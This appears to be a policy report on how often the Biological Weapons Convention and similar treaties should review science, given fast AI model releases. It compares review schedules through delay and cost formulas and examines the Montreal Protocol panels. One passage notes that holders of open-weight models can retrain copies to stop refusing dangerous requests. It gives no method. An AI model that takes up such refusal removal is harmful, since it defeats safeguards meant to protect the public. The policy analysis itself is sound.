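# How often treaty bodies should review science when AI models are released every few months

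## Treaty science review and why its timing is in dispute

Governments that join an arms control or environmental treaty usually agree to review the science behind it periodically. Chemists make new compounds and biologists find new ways to alter organisms, so rules written for one decade's technology may not cover the next's. Treaty science review means collecting such developments, judging what they mean for the treaty and advising its members. Its timing matters because the advice is useful only while governments can still act on it.

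The dispute over timing is sharpest in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Its members hold a full review about every five years, while companies and universities now release AI models that matter for biology every few months.

### What the Convention bans and who runs it

The BWC, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists 189 members. Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological weapons, and Article III bans them from helping anyone else get them. Article IV requires each government to enforce the ban on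 its own territory. Article X commits members to share biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries care about that article at least as much as about the others.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines its ban by purpose and does not list specific germs. UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* explains that Article I covers any microbe or toxin, natural or artificial and however produced, whose type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A virus newly designed on a computer therefore falls under the ban on the same terms as anthrax. According to the same source, the members reaffirmed in 2016 that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments.

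So the members need scientific review to keep their enforcement of the ban up to date, rather than the ban itself. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists some ways new biology could matter: it could undermine export controls, change how useful a government thinks a biological weapon would be, or make outbreaks easier to detect and respond to.

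The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no organisation to carry it out, no inspectors and no standing scientific advisory board. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has all three through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 1991 the BWC review conference set up an expert group to identify possible verification measures. Negotiations on a binding protocol followed but collapsed in 2001. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult it directly or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution.

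The BWC has a calendar of meetings and a very small office. The review conference, which meets about every five years, examines how the treaty is working and makes decisions. Nine have taken place since 1980, and the tenth is due by 2027. Between review conferences, the Meeting of States Parties is held in Geneva for three days each year. According to the BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022), the yearly meeting manages the programme of work between conferences, handles budgets and organisation, and tracks progress in recruiting new members. The next review conference then considers what the yearly meetings have produced and decides on any further action. Members disagree about whether the yearly meeting could also act on scientific advice.

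The office is the Implementation Support Unit, which the members agreed to create in 2006. UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) reported that it began work in 2007 with three professional officers. The 2022 conference gave it one more post, for 2023 to 2027 only. The unit mainly organises meetings, circulates documents and puts members in touch with one another and, when they ask, with scientific bodies. UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) puts the treaty's annual budget at just over $2.1 million. Almost two-thirds of the members pay less than $1,000 a year. A standing panel of scientists would be a noticeable expense on that scale.

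The members have relied on ad hoc expert panels and on papers that national delegations choose to submit for scientific input. *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025), reports that only twelve members, plus the Non-Aligned Movement as a group, submitted papers on science or science advice between the 2016 and 2022 conferences. Countries with few biologists in government depend on what other members choose to submit.

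Every meeting decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block a text. In 2022 the delegates spent eleven meetings going through the treaty article by article and could not agree on the result. A draft final declaration also failed on the last day, and the conference adopted only a procedural record and a set of decisions about future work. At the 2024 annual meeting, none of the three regional groups nominated a chair, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2024 Meeting of States Parties* (2024). The delegates appointed a Bulgarian ambassador solely to oversee the report, set the dates for 2025 and closed the meeting on the first of its three scheduled days.

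### Article XII

Article XII called for a conference in Geneva to review how the treaty was operating, five years after it entered into force or sooner if a majority of members asked. The legal basis for science review is a single sentence in that article, which states that the conference's review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention".

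This article provides for only one conference. The members set the five-year interval in later decisions, and in 2022 they reaffirmed that they would hold review conferences "at least every five years". That wording lets them meet more often, so a faster schedule would not seem to need an amendment to the treaty. In practice, the nine conferences held between 1980 and 2022 were five and a quarter years apart on average. The last gap was six years because the pandemic pushed the conference due by 2021 to the end of 2022.

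Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention also obliges the members to take science into account without giving the task to anybody. There is no panel, no method and no required report. For the 2022 conference, the Implementation Support Unit compiled a background paper on new scientific developments from information that members had sent in, but this fell well short of an assessment. Revill and colleagues trace calls for a more systematic review back to a statement by Argentina at the first conference, in 1980. When they surveyed the members, 39 of the 42 that replied supported some standing mechanism. The survey was voluntary and more than three-quarters of the members did not answer, so it is weak evidence about the membership as a whole. It does suggest that the disagreement is mostly about the mechanism's form, membership and timing.

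### Three rhythms, and two further delays

Treaty bodies review science in roughly three rhythms, and many of them use more than one.

The most common schedule is a fixed cycle of several years. The panels that advise the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, write full assessments every four years. The Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons prepares a report for each five-yearly review of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A long cycle gives authors time to read widely and debate, and governments receive the report when they are meeting to make decisions. But a discovery made just after the authors finish has to wait several years for the next report.

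A yearly report shortens that wait, but it means more work for unpaid experts and may contain little new in a quiet year. The BWC has a further difficulty because the body that meets yearly has narrow and disputed powers.

An on-demand assessment starts when somebody asks for it or when an event triggers it. The OPCW's version is the temporary working group, a set of experts who advise on one subject for a limited period. An on-demand assessment doesn't have to wait for a scheduled date, but somebody has to notice the problem, the members or the head of the organisation have to agree on the question, and then somebody has to choose the experts and find the money.

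A treaty body's review interval is how often it reports. The interval does not determine how quickly governments respond, though people tend to argue as if it did. Advice time runs from when a question is asked, or a development appears, until scientists deliver advice on it. Decision time runs from that delivery until the members decide something. A body with a short interval can still have a long decision time, as happened under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In its 2018 to 2020 programme, members held expert meetings every year, apart from pandemic delays, and each meeting wrote a factual report for the Meeting of States Parties. The rules, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2019) restated them, required consensus for any conclusion. The Meetings of States Parties considered several ways of recording what the experts had discussed but agreed on none, and in 2022 the review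 conference formally regretted the lack of an agreed outcome. Because the members never reached a decision, holding the expert meetings twice as often would not have helped.

Efforts to build a better system have also been slow. In December 2022 the members decided to develop a mechanism to review science and advise them, and asked a Working Group open to all members to design it. The group reports to the tenth review conference in 2027, so the mechanism cannot begin before then unless members call a special conference. The group was still negotiating its draft in August 2026, when delegations provisionally agreed on a compromise between yearly and five-yearly reporting. Its last session is due in December. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, also records the chair's warning that some decisions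 may have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, unless members find a way for the 2027 conference to put them into effect at once.

### General, biological and open-weight models

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets the values of a very large collection of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file of weights and powerful enough computers can run the model.

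A general AI model learns from a broad mix of text, images and computer code and can do many tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use models of this type. In biology, such a model can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed.

A biological AI model learns from data such as protein structures or genomes and predicts or designs biological molecules. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Other models propose sequences that do not occur in nature. In his opening remarks at the August 2026 session, the Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design new viruses.

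However, a design must be turned into a working weapon. UNODA's booklet notes that a number of experts still see considerable scientific and practical hurdles to weaponising and spreading a biological agent, particularly for groups without state backing. Governments would want a scientific review to assess how far AI models lower those hurdles.

General and biological models can both be open-weight, meaning that the publisher has put the file of weights where anyone can download it. A developer that keeps the weights private instead sells or lends access to the model. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse it, record it or block the user, and can repair or withdraw the model overnight. Each copy of an open-weight model runs on its holder's machine and needs no contact with the publisher. The publisher can take down the download page or change the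 licence for the future, and a court might order websites to stop hosting the file, but none of this affects the copies people already have. Holders can also train a copy further, including so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and researchers have measured how much effort that takes.

Governments can stop factories from making more of an industrial chemical even if scientists discover its harm late, but once a model with dangerous capabilities has been published, they can only prepare for its misuse and can no longer influence its release. Advice on release is therefore useful only during the warning time, which is the period between a capability's first appearance, often in a model that its developer keeps private, and its arrival in an open-weight model.

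### What a slow review could still tell governments

How often treaty bodies should review science depends largely on what governments want to know. A question about one particular model, such as whether its developer should publish the weights, needs an answer within weeks, so a yearly report will usually come too late. Questions about a type of capability can be reviewed less often. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is growing and spreading the agent, and that changes slowly, a careful report every few years might stay correct through many generations of models. Those who want faster review would reply that nobody knows beforehand which model will make the report wrong. UNODA's booklet urges members to monitor the convergence of biology with AI "on an ongoing basis", which a conference held every five years cannot do.

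Several kinds of evidence bear on how often reviews should happen, but none settles the question alone. The simplest is a calculation of how long a new development would wait for a decision, on average and at worst, given the interval between reviews and the time needed to produce advice and reach a decision. This shows which delay is largest, but not whether the advice would be good or whether governments would follow it.

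Treaties that have used these rhythms for decades provide better evidence on that point. The Montreal Protocol's panels work on all three, and the treaty's history shows what its members did with the reports. But the panels dealt with a limited set of chemicals from identifiable producers, which is an easier case than software that anyone can copy. The OPCW's temporary working groups are closer in subject, and their dates show directly how long the advice took. However, they had a permanent organisation behind them, and the BWC, with an office of about four people, could not assume the same speed.

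The 2026 negotiating record shows what governments will accept, at least provisionally, since delegates treat each agreed paragraph as binding only if they later agree on the whole text. Trials of faster scientific assessment can show how quickly experts can produce sound work, but not that 189 governments would accept it by consensus. Experiments on open-weight models test the premise of the whole argument, that release is final and safeguards do not survive it. However, researchers run these experiments in laboratories on particular models, and someone who removes a model's refusals has still not made a pathogen. The last source of evidence is the few cases in which a hazard became public before any review had dealt with it, which show what governments changed afterward.

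## How much delay each review schedule adds

How long a development relevant to a treaty waits for advice depends on the review interval, T months, and the writing time, P months, between the date when a panel stops taking in new material and the date when it delivers its report. A development waits P months if it appears just before the cut-off, and T + P months if it appears just after, because it has to wait for the next cut-off before the writing starts. If developments are equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait is T/2 + P months. This calculation is original to this comparison, and the writing times used in it are assumptions.

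### Waiting for the calendar and waiting for the writers

If reviews happen every five years and a full assessment takes 12 months to write, the average wait is 30 + 12 = 42 months and the longest is 60 + 12 = 72 months, assuming that conferences happen on time. With a six-year interval, which BWC members had before their 2022 conference, the average rises to 48 months and the longest to 84.

A yearly report has to be shorter, so suppose it takes six months to write. The average wait falls to 12 months and the longest to 18.

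T drops out of the formula for an on-demand assessment. The nearest real example is the chemical weapons treaty's group on AI, which took 20 months from its announcement in July 2024 to its report in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A special group that works at this pace is slower than even the worst case for a yearly report, though people tend to think of special groups as the fast option.

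The group would give advice sooner than the five-yearly review for developments in 52 of every 60 months. The exceptions are developments in the last eight months before the review's cut-off. To beat the yearly report on average, a group would have to deliver within a year of the development, including the time it takes somebody to notice the problem and ask for advice. The 20 months don't include that time. Noticing may be slow for AI models because no agreed event triggers a request. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lists the lack of standard capability thresholds among the gaps in developers' safety practice.

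Under a five-yearly schedule, 30 of the 42 months of delay are spent waiting for the next scheduled review, so meeting more often helps a great deal. Under a yearly schedule, waiting and writing each take six months. Moving to half-yearly reports would save three months on average, and so would halving the writing time.

The delays above cover only advice time. If members make decisions only at a five-yearly conference, yearly reports shorten the wait for a decision only slightly. Suppose the last yearly report before the conference arrives just in time for it. A development then waits between 6 and 66 months for a decision, or 36 on average, compared with 42 under a single five-yearly report. The six months saved come entirely from the shorter writing time. The other yearly reports give governments earlier information that they can use at home, but yearly reports speed up collective decisions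 much only if the yearly meeting can act on them.

### Counting the wait in general models

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly AI changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one index of how capable general models are, and records which model leads it at each date. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place for a median of about seven weeks each, and none lasted 100 days. The average is similar, with 16 changes of leader between 29 February 2024 and 23 April 2026, or one every 49 days.

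If that pace held, the leader would change as follows while a treaty's members waited.

| Schedule | Average wait for advice | Longest wait | Changes of leader during the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years, 12 months to write | 42 months | 72 months | 26 |
| Every year, 6 months to write | 12 months | 18 months | 7 |
| Special group, 20 months from its announcement | 20 months | 20 months, plus any time before the announcement | 12 |

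These counts exaggerate how much there would be to review. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and some leaders were modest upgrades of the same company's previous model. The index also measures general ability and does not test biology separately. The leading score itself is a steadier measure. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's fitted trend. For comparison, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored a little under 9 points higher than GPT-5 (August 2025). If the trend continues, the leading score will rise by rather more than one such gap in a year, and by between five and six in 42 months. A report would still miss a lot, but much less than the count of 26 new leaders suggests.

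### Biological models move differently

Biological AI models have no single ranking, so nobody can say how long the best one stays in front, but release dates give a rough idea. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and other molecules, in May 2024. EvolutionaryScale followed in June with ESM3, a protein design model. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* dates the release of Evo, a model trained on the DNA of simple organisms, to that autumn. Its successor, Evo 2, came out with open weights on 19 February 2025, according to the developer's announcement, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. On 27 May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released a set of open protein models that included ESMFold2 (Biohub 2026). These five prominent releases came over about two years, with gaps of one to fifteen months,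 though a different selection of models would give different gaps.

Epoch AI searched the scientific literature for biological AI models released since September 2024 and found 1,196, which is more than 45 a month even if the search had run up to October 2026. It classed 72 as notable, or about three a month, including the leading general models. Most of the rest were small academic projects, and about one in five was an adaptation of an existing model. A single family of protein models, ESM-2, was the base for 58 of them. A review panel could not read up on 45 new models a month, but it might not need to if it closely watched the few base models from which the others derive.

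It is less clear whether the field as a whole is speeding up than it is for general models. Villalobos and Atanasov, also of Epoch AI, found that biological models grew rapidly in scale from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. Epoch AI concluded that gaps in the data did not explain the slowdown. But scale here means the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to what a biological model can do. The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth of the computing power of the largest general ones, and Epoch AI thinks biological models are held back more by a shortage of good data than by a shortage of computers. If so, progress might come in jumps when large new datasets are published, and a fixed review schedule is badly suited to that pattern.

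The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a seasonal bulletin from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington, reported "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools between March and May 2026 and described the policy changes as more consequential.

Biological models would take longer to review in one respect. Developers of leading general models now routinely test them for dangerous biological abilities before release and publish some information about the results. A panel could start from those documents, even if it had doubts about them. Only 2.5% of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's count came with a documented risk assessment, and most of those were general models. For a typical biological model, the panel would have to do the first assessment itself, so P would be longer for the models most specific to the treaty.

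### One preprint, three calendars

For example, on 17 September 2025 researchers posted a preprint reporting working genomes that AI models had designed for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Science News covered the preprint in *AI generated its first working genome* and noted that other scientists had not yet reviewed the work. The peer-reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* on 6 August 2026, nearly eleven months later.

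Under the five-yearly calendar, the preprint will wait between 15 and 27 months for review. The tenth conference is due in 2027, but members have not yet fixed the dates. This wait is well below the 42-month average only because the preprint happened to appear 33 months after the 2022 review conference, more than halfway through the interval. A result finished in early 2023 would have waited more than four years.

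The BWC has no yearly scientific report, but suppose it had one, timed for the Meeting of States Parties. The 2025 meeting ran from 15 to 17 December, three months after the preprint appeared, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*, a calendar entry from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. With six months for writing, the panel would have stopped taking in material in June 2025 and missed the preprint. The next yearly meeting is on 14–16 December 2026 (CBW Events, 2025), so even a yearly report would not have covered the preprint until 15 months after it appeared.

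Someone would have had to request a special group. The members' next formal yearly meeting was in December 2025, and a group announced then and working at the chemical treaty's pace would report in August 2027. That might be too late for the review conference, depending on its date.

The results change again if the panel declines to rely on preprints, as a cautious panel might. A five-yearly report that takes 12 months to write could include the *Science* paper only if the conference met in August 2027 or later. If it met in the spring, the paper would have to wait for the next conference, around 2032. The yearly report would include it in December 2027. Peer review adds a delay that the formula leaves out, and for Evo 2 that delay was even longer. *With Evo 2, AI can model and design the genetic code* (2026) announced the model's publication in *Nature* on 4 March 2026, more than a year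 after the preprint. By then people had downloaded the model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face over 100,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026).

The weights of Evo 2, one of the two models used to design the bacteriophages, had been public for seven months when the preprint appeared. Advice on whether to release the model would have had to come before anyone had shown what it could do, so the warning time was negative. A review schedule of any length starts from a visible development, and for open models that development may come after the release.

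### What frequent review costs

If more frequent review were free, nobody would have reason to wait. Suppose that each review costs c, and that out-of-date advice does harm which grows steadily with its age, at a rate a. The cost of reviews, spread over the interval, is c/T per month. Advice that gets staler from zero to T months has an average age of T/2, so the harm averages aT/2 per month. The total is c/T + aT/2. A short interval makes the first term large and a long interval makes the second term large. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, that is where c/T² = a/2, which gives

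T = √(2c/a).

Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to restock a warehouse. (The writing time adds a fixed amount, aP, whatever the interval, so it raises the cost without changing the best T.)

Because of the square root, the best interval only halves when a field moves four times as fast and advice goes stale four times as quickly. This weakens the case for going straight from five-yearly to yearly review because AI is fast. If five years was the right interval before, one year would be right only if advice went stale 25 times as quickly or reviews became 25 times cheaper. A combination would also work, such as advice going stale five times as quickly and reviews becoming five times cheaper.

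But five years may never have been the right interval. If, for illustration, a review costs $500,000, nearly a quarter of the BWC's annual budget, then yearly review is the best choice when year-old advice does about $83,000 more harm per month than fresh advice. That is about $440 a month for each of the 189 members, which is very little compared with the cost of even a small outbreak. However, stale advice does harm only if governments would have acted differently on fresh advice. If they would have done nothing, a is zero and it is best never to review. So the case for frequent review depends on whether governments would act on the advice at least as much as on the speed of AI.

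For the BWC too, c is mainly the work of delegations rather than money, because they have to read the report, send people to Geneva and argue about the text. CBW Events (2026) counted 50 working days that the Working Group had spent on the substance of its proposals before its August 2026 session. It judged that if that session failed, many members would not want to put four more years of resources into a process that might not be productive. For a small delegation that covers several treaties, a yearly review might be a much greater burden than the annual budget suggests.

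The total cost is fairly insensitive to errors in T. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises it by only a quarter, while one five times too long or too short raises it to 2.6 times the minimum. If the formula included everything that matters, an interval of two or three years would be a reasonable hedge between one year and five.

### When late advice cannot undo the harm

The formula assumes that the harm from stale advice stops once the panel updates the advice. This is roughly true of an out-of-date list of controlled equipment, but not of published model weights. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about the European Union's partial exemption for openly released models: "release decisions determine whether downstream safeguards remain enforceable at all".

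For release decisions, the figure to calculate is the chance that advice arrives within the warning time, W, not the average wait. If W is shorter than the writing time, P, the chance is zero. If W is longer than P plus the time between reviews, T, advice always arrives in time. In between, the chance is (W − P)/T. The table below gives the share of developments on which advice would arrive in time, optimistically assuming that somebody asks for the special group on the first day.

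| Warning time | Every five years | Every year | Special group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 24 months | 20% | 100% | 100% |

On Epoch AI's index, open-weight general models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026. With a lag that short, replacing five-yearly reports with yearly ones makes no difference, because a report takes six months to write, which is longer than the lag. If the lag were 24 months, the same change would make a very large difference. Neither case fits square-root reasoning, in which each shortening of the interval brings a modest gain.

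The best interval changes too. Let h be the harm per month from releases that advice came too late to influence. For any interval T longer than W − P, the total cost per month is c/T + h(1 − (W − P)/T), which equals h + [c − h(W − P)]/T. If one review costs less than the harm expected over W − P months, the bracket is negative, so shortening the interval lowers the total until T reaches W − P. That is the best interval, because all the advice then arrives in time and more frequent reviews only add cost. If one review costs more than that harm, no schedule is worth its cost on these grounds.

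If the warning time is 24 months and writing takes six, the best interval between reviews is 18 months. If the field moves four times as fast, the warning time falls to six months. Writing then takes up all of the warning time, so no interval works, and only faster writing would help. The square-root rule misses this and would halve the interval to nine months.

The calculation overstates the benefit of review in two ways. It assumes that timely advice prevents the harm, although BWC members have no say over what a company or university publishes. It also leaves out the time members take to decide, and any months spent reaching a consensus must also fit within W. However, some of the harm can still be reduced after a release. Governments can improve disease surveillance or ask companies that make DNA to check their orders, and the ordinary formula is a fair guide for advice on those measures.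 The value of h is also unknown, and it may be small if making a weapon remains difficult in practice.

### Thinner evidence and tired experts

The formulas treat all reports as equally good, but a yearly report has less evidence to draw on, which is an argument for longer cycles. If studies were independent and of similar quality, the uncertainty of a conclusion would shrink with the square root of their number, so a report that drew on one year's studies would be about 2.2 times as uncertain as one that drew on five years' worth. A sensible panel would keep the older studies and add the new ones, which removes most of this disadvantage for slow-moving questions. New capabilities have no older studies, so the panel would often have to choose between relying on a preprint and reporting nothing. A panel that reported the September 2025 preprint as established would have been vindicated eleven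 months later, but some other preprints would turn out to be wrong.

Experts' time is a more practical limit. The OPCW's group on AI, partly funded by the European Union and the United States, had 15 members from 14 countries. In one year they held three full meetings, two in The Hague and one in Shanghai, and biweekly calls from March to November, then met again in December to draft. They heard 26 presentations, ten of them from members. People can do that once on top of a job, but a yearly review would ask for it every year, from specialists who understand both AI and biological weapons and whom governments and companies also want. Some would drop out, and some who stayed would have the time but not enough expertise, so the reports might come out on schedule but get worse.

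OPCW's group found that, given the pace of change, no single time-limited assessment could remain sufficient, and it suggested that staff assessments, expert meetings and smaller focus groups continue the monitoring. The square-root rule supports dividing the work this way, because c can differ between reviews. If a short update takes a hundredth of the resources of a full assessment, the best interval for it is a tenth as long, so a five-yearly assessment would be paired with an update every six months. NTI already publishes its scans more often than that. A quarterly note that took a month to write would reach governments up to four months after a development it covered, and given the current lag between closed and open models, a four-month delay leaves no time for a decision.

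## The Montreal Protocol panels: four-yearly, yearly and on request

The experts who advise the Montreal Protocol write a full assessment every four years and short reports every year, and they answer specific questions when governments ask. Governments agreed the treaty in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Its 198 members, called parties, meet every year to make decisions, and a working group open to all of them meets a few months earlier to prepare. The experts have done this work for more than thirty years, so there is a long record of how long their advice took and what the parties did with it.

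### Article 6 and the three panels

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to assess the treaty's control measures "at least every four years", beginning in 1990, on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information (*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty). The assessment is narrower in scope than a review under Article XII of the BWC. It covers whether the limits on particular chemicals are still right, so it can lead straight to a proposal to change a limit.

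The Montreal Protocol has three assessment panels, which date from 1989. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026) describes how they are organised. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies how much of each gas is in the air, where it comes from and how the ozone layer is responding. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, with 32 members, studies what ozone loss and ultraviolet light do to people, plants and animals. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises on whether industry can do without a chemical, and at what cost. It has 19 members and five committees of 14 to 38 people each, on foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, the pesticide methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses.

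TEAP is the only panel for which the parties have set membership and procedures in formal terms of reference. According to the Ozone Secretariat's record, Ashley Woodcock, speaking for TEAP, told delegates that its advice was always policy-neutral.

The experts are volunteers, which keeps the panels cheap. Their meetings, and travel for members from developing countries, cost about $1.04 million from 2022 to 2025, or some $260,000 a year, about an eighth of the BWC's annual budget. Another treaty could not buy the same advice for that price, because the figure leaves out the experts' time, the secretariat's staff and the research that the panels assess. Most of the scientists come from rich countries. The treaty pays for only six experts from developing countries to join the 66 or so people at the scientific panel's review meeting. That balance would probably be hard to accept in the BWC,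 where many developing countries already worry about who controls the advice.

### One assessment cycle

Each cycle starts when the parties tell the panels what to cover. The panels write their assessments, and the parties discuss them at a yearly meeting, where they can then set the topics for the next assessment.

The last stage of the 2022 cycle began when the scientific panel's lead authors, editors and outside reviewers met in Geneva on 25–29 July 2022 to settle the conclusions. The environmental panel met in Sweden in September. On 9 January 2023 the UN Environment Programme announced the main findings. Xinhua's *UNEP says ozone layer recovery on track* (2023) reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances and that the ozone layer could recover within about four decades. The heads of all three panels met in London on 20–21 April to combine their findings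 in one synthesis report. According to IISD, delegates examined the panels' reports at the working group meeting in Bangkok on 3–7 July. The parties held their decision-making meeting in Nairobi that October.

The findings therefore came out a little over five months after the review meeting, and the parties could act on them nine months later. If the July meeting was roughly the cut-off for new material, the delay formula gives an average wait for advice of about 30 months and a maximum of about 54, not counting the nine months before the parties could decide.

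At the Nairobi meeting in October 2023, the parties also listed topics for the 2026 reports, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/3*. One topic is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel has described its main concerns about this as changes in ultraviolet light, ecosystems and air quality. The scientific panel's steering committee met in York in April 2025 to plan its part. In July 2026 the secretariat expected the panels to finish at the end of the year and the parties to review the reports in 2027. The parties will then set the topics for an assessment due in 2030. A subject left off the 2023 list could therefore wait until 2030 for a full treatment, unless somebody raised it another way.

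### Yearly reports and task forces

All three panels write yearly progress reports on new developments. The technology and economic panel, its committees and the environmental panel meet every year to prepare theirs, while the heads of the scientific panel consult one another and other leading scientists instead.

The parties can also ask a panel a specific question, and TEAP often forms a temporary task force to answer it. Three of the four volumes that TEAP produced in 2026, listed in its *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), came from such requests. Two estimate how much money developing countries will need from the Multilateral Fund, which helps them pay for giving up the chemicals, and the third deals with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. The fourth volume is the yearly progress report. The parties asked for the funding estimate and the HFC-23 analysis in November 2025. The first funding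 volume arrived six months later, in May 2026, and the HFC-23 volume after ten months, in September.

Prompt advice did not settle the size of the fund. TEAP estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.282–1.755 billion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In November the parties agreed on $695 million (VietnamPlus, *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2*, 2026), little more than half the low end of that range. Three years earlier, they had provided $965 million against an estimated need of about $1 billion. The schedule was much the same both times, but donors now had less confidence in the estimate. In July 2026 the United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist", and Australia joined it in arguing that the last round had far exceeded what developing countries needed.

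The parties may soon make the yearly reports less frequent. The treaty's trust fund would fall below its required reserve by 2031 if nothing changed, so in July 2026 the secretariat set out ways to save money. Under one option, the parties would meet every two years, and the panels could write progress reports every four years, halfway between full assessments. The full assessments would stay on their present cycle, and TEAP, unlike the other panels, would still meet in person every year. The secretariat seems to regard the yearly report as the easiest of the three kinds of report to cut.

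### How the parties turn advice into binding limits

Article 2 of the Protocol allows the parties to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers, without each government having to ratify the change. The treaty calls this an adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the procedure:

1. The parties decide on the basis of an Article 6 assessment whether to cut production or consumption further, and by how much and when.
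2. The secretariat sends any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they have exhausted every effort, they can vote, and the proposal needs two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every party. Unless the parties choose another date, it takes effect six months after the official notice of it goes out.

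If a party had proposed an adjustment as soon as the 2022 findings came out in January 2023, the October meeting could have adopted it, and it would have bound all the parties by about the spring of 2024, some 15 or 16 months after the findings. The early parties moved at least as fast. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they adopted their first cuts on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later.

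Adjustments are faster than amendments, but they apply only to chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which governments have to ratify. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older chemicals. It came into force in January 2019, and 25 of the 198 parties had still not ratified it in July 2026.

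The parties have never used the vote. When two countries competed for a committee seat in 2026, the head of the secretariat warned that a vote would be the first in the treaty's history, and the parties found a compromise. In practice, the Protocol runs on consensus, as the BWC does. But under the Protocol, a government holding out alone knows that the others could outvote it. This may make it more willing to compromise, though the absence of votes doesn't prove that.

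### The CFC-11 emissions

The hardest test of the system began with CFC-11, a chlorofluorocarbon that manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam and to run large chillers. Developed countries stopped producing it in 1996, except for some to supply developing countries, and developing countries stopped in 2010. Some still leaks from old foam and equipment, which specialists call the bank, but that leakage should shrink every year.

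Two independent networks of stations sample the air at remote sites around the world. CFC-11 breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so scientists can work out from its concentration how much has been emitted. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) report in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* that the concentration fell by 0.8% a year between 2002 and 2012 but by only 0.5% a year between 2014 and 2018. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions in 2014–2016 had been about 13,000 (±5,000) tonnes a year higher than in 2002–2012, which suggested that someone was making CFC-11 again.

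The rise began in 2013, five years before that paper. In those years the panels completed the 2014 assessment and several yearly reports without raising an alarm. More frequent reviews would probably not have helped much, because the rise appeared as a small change in a slow decline, and scientists needed several years of measurements to be sure of it.

On 9 November 2018, at their next decision-making meeting, the parties asked two panels to investigate (InforMEA, *Decision XXX/3*, 2018). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/3* lists the deadlines. The scientific panel was to send a preliminary report to the working group in July 2019, an update to the parties that November and a final report in 2020. TEAP was to look for the likely sources and deliver a preliminary report in July 2019 and a final one that November. Governments with relevant information had until 1 March 2019 to send it.

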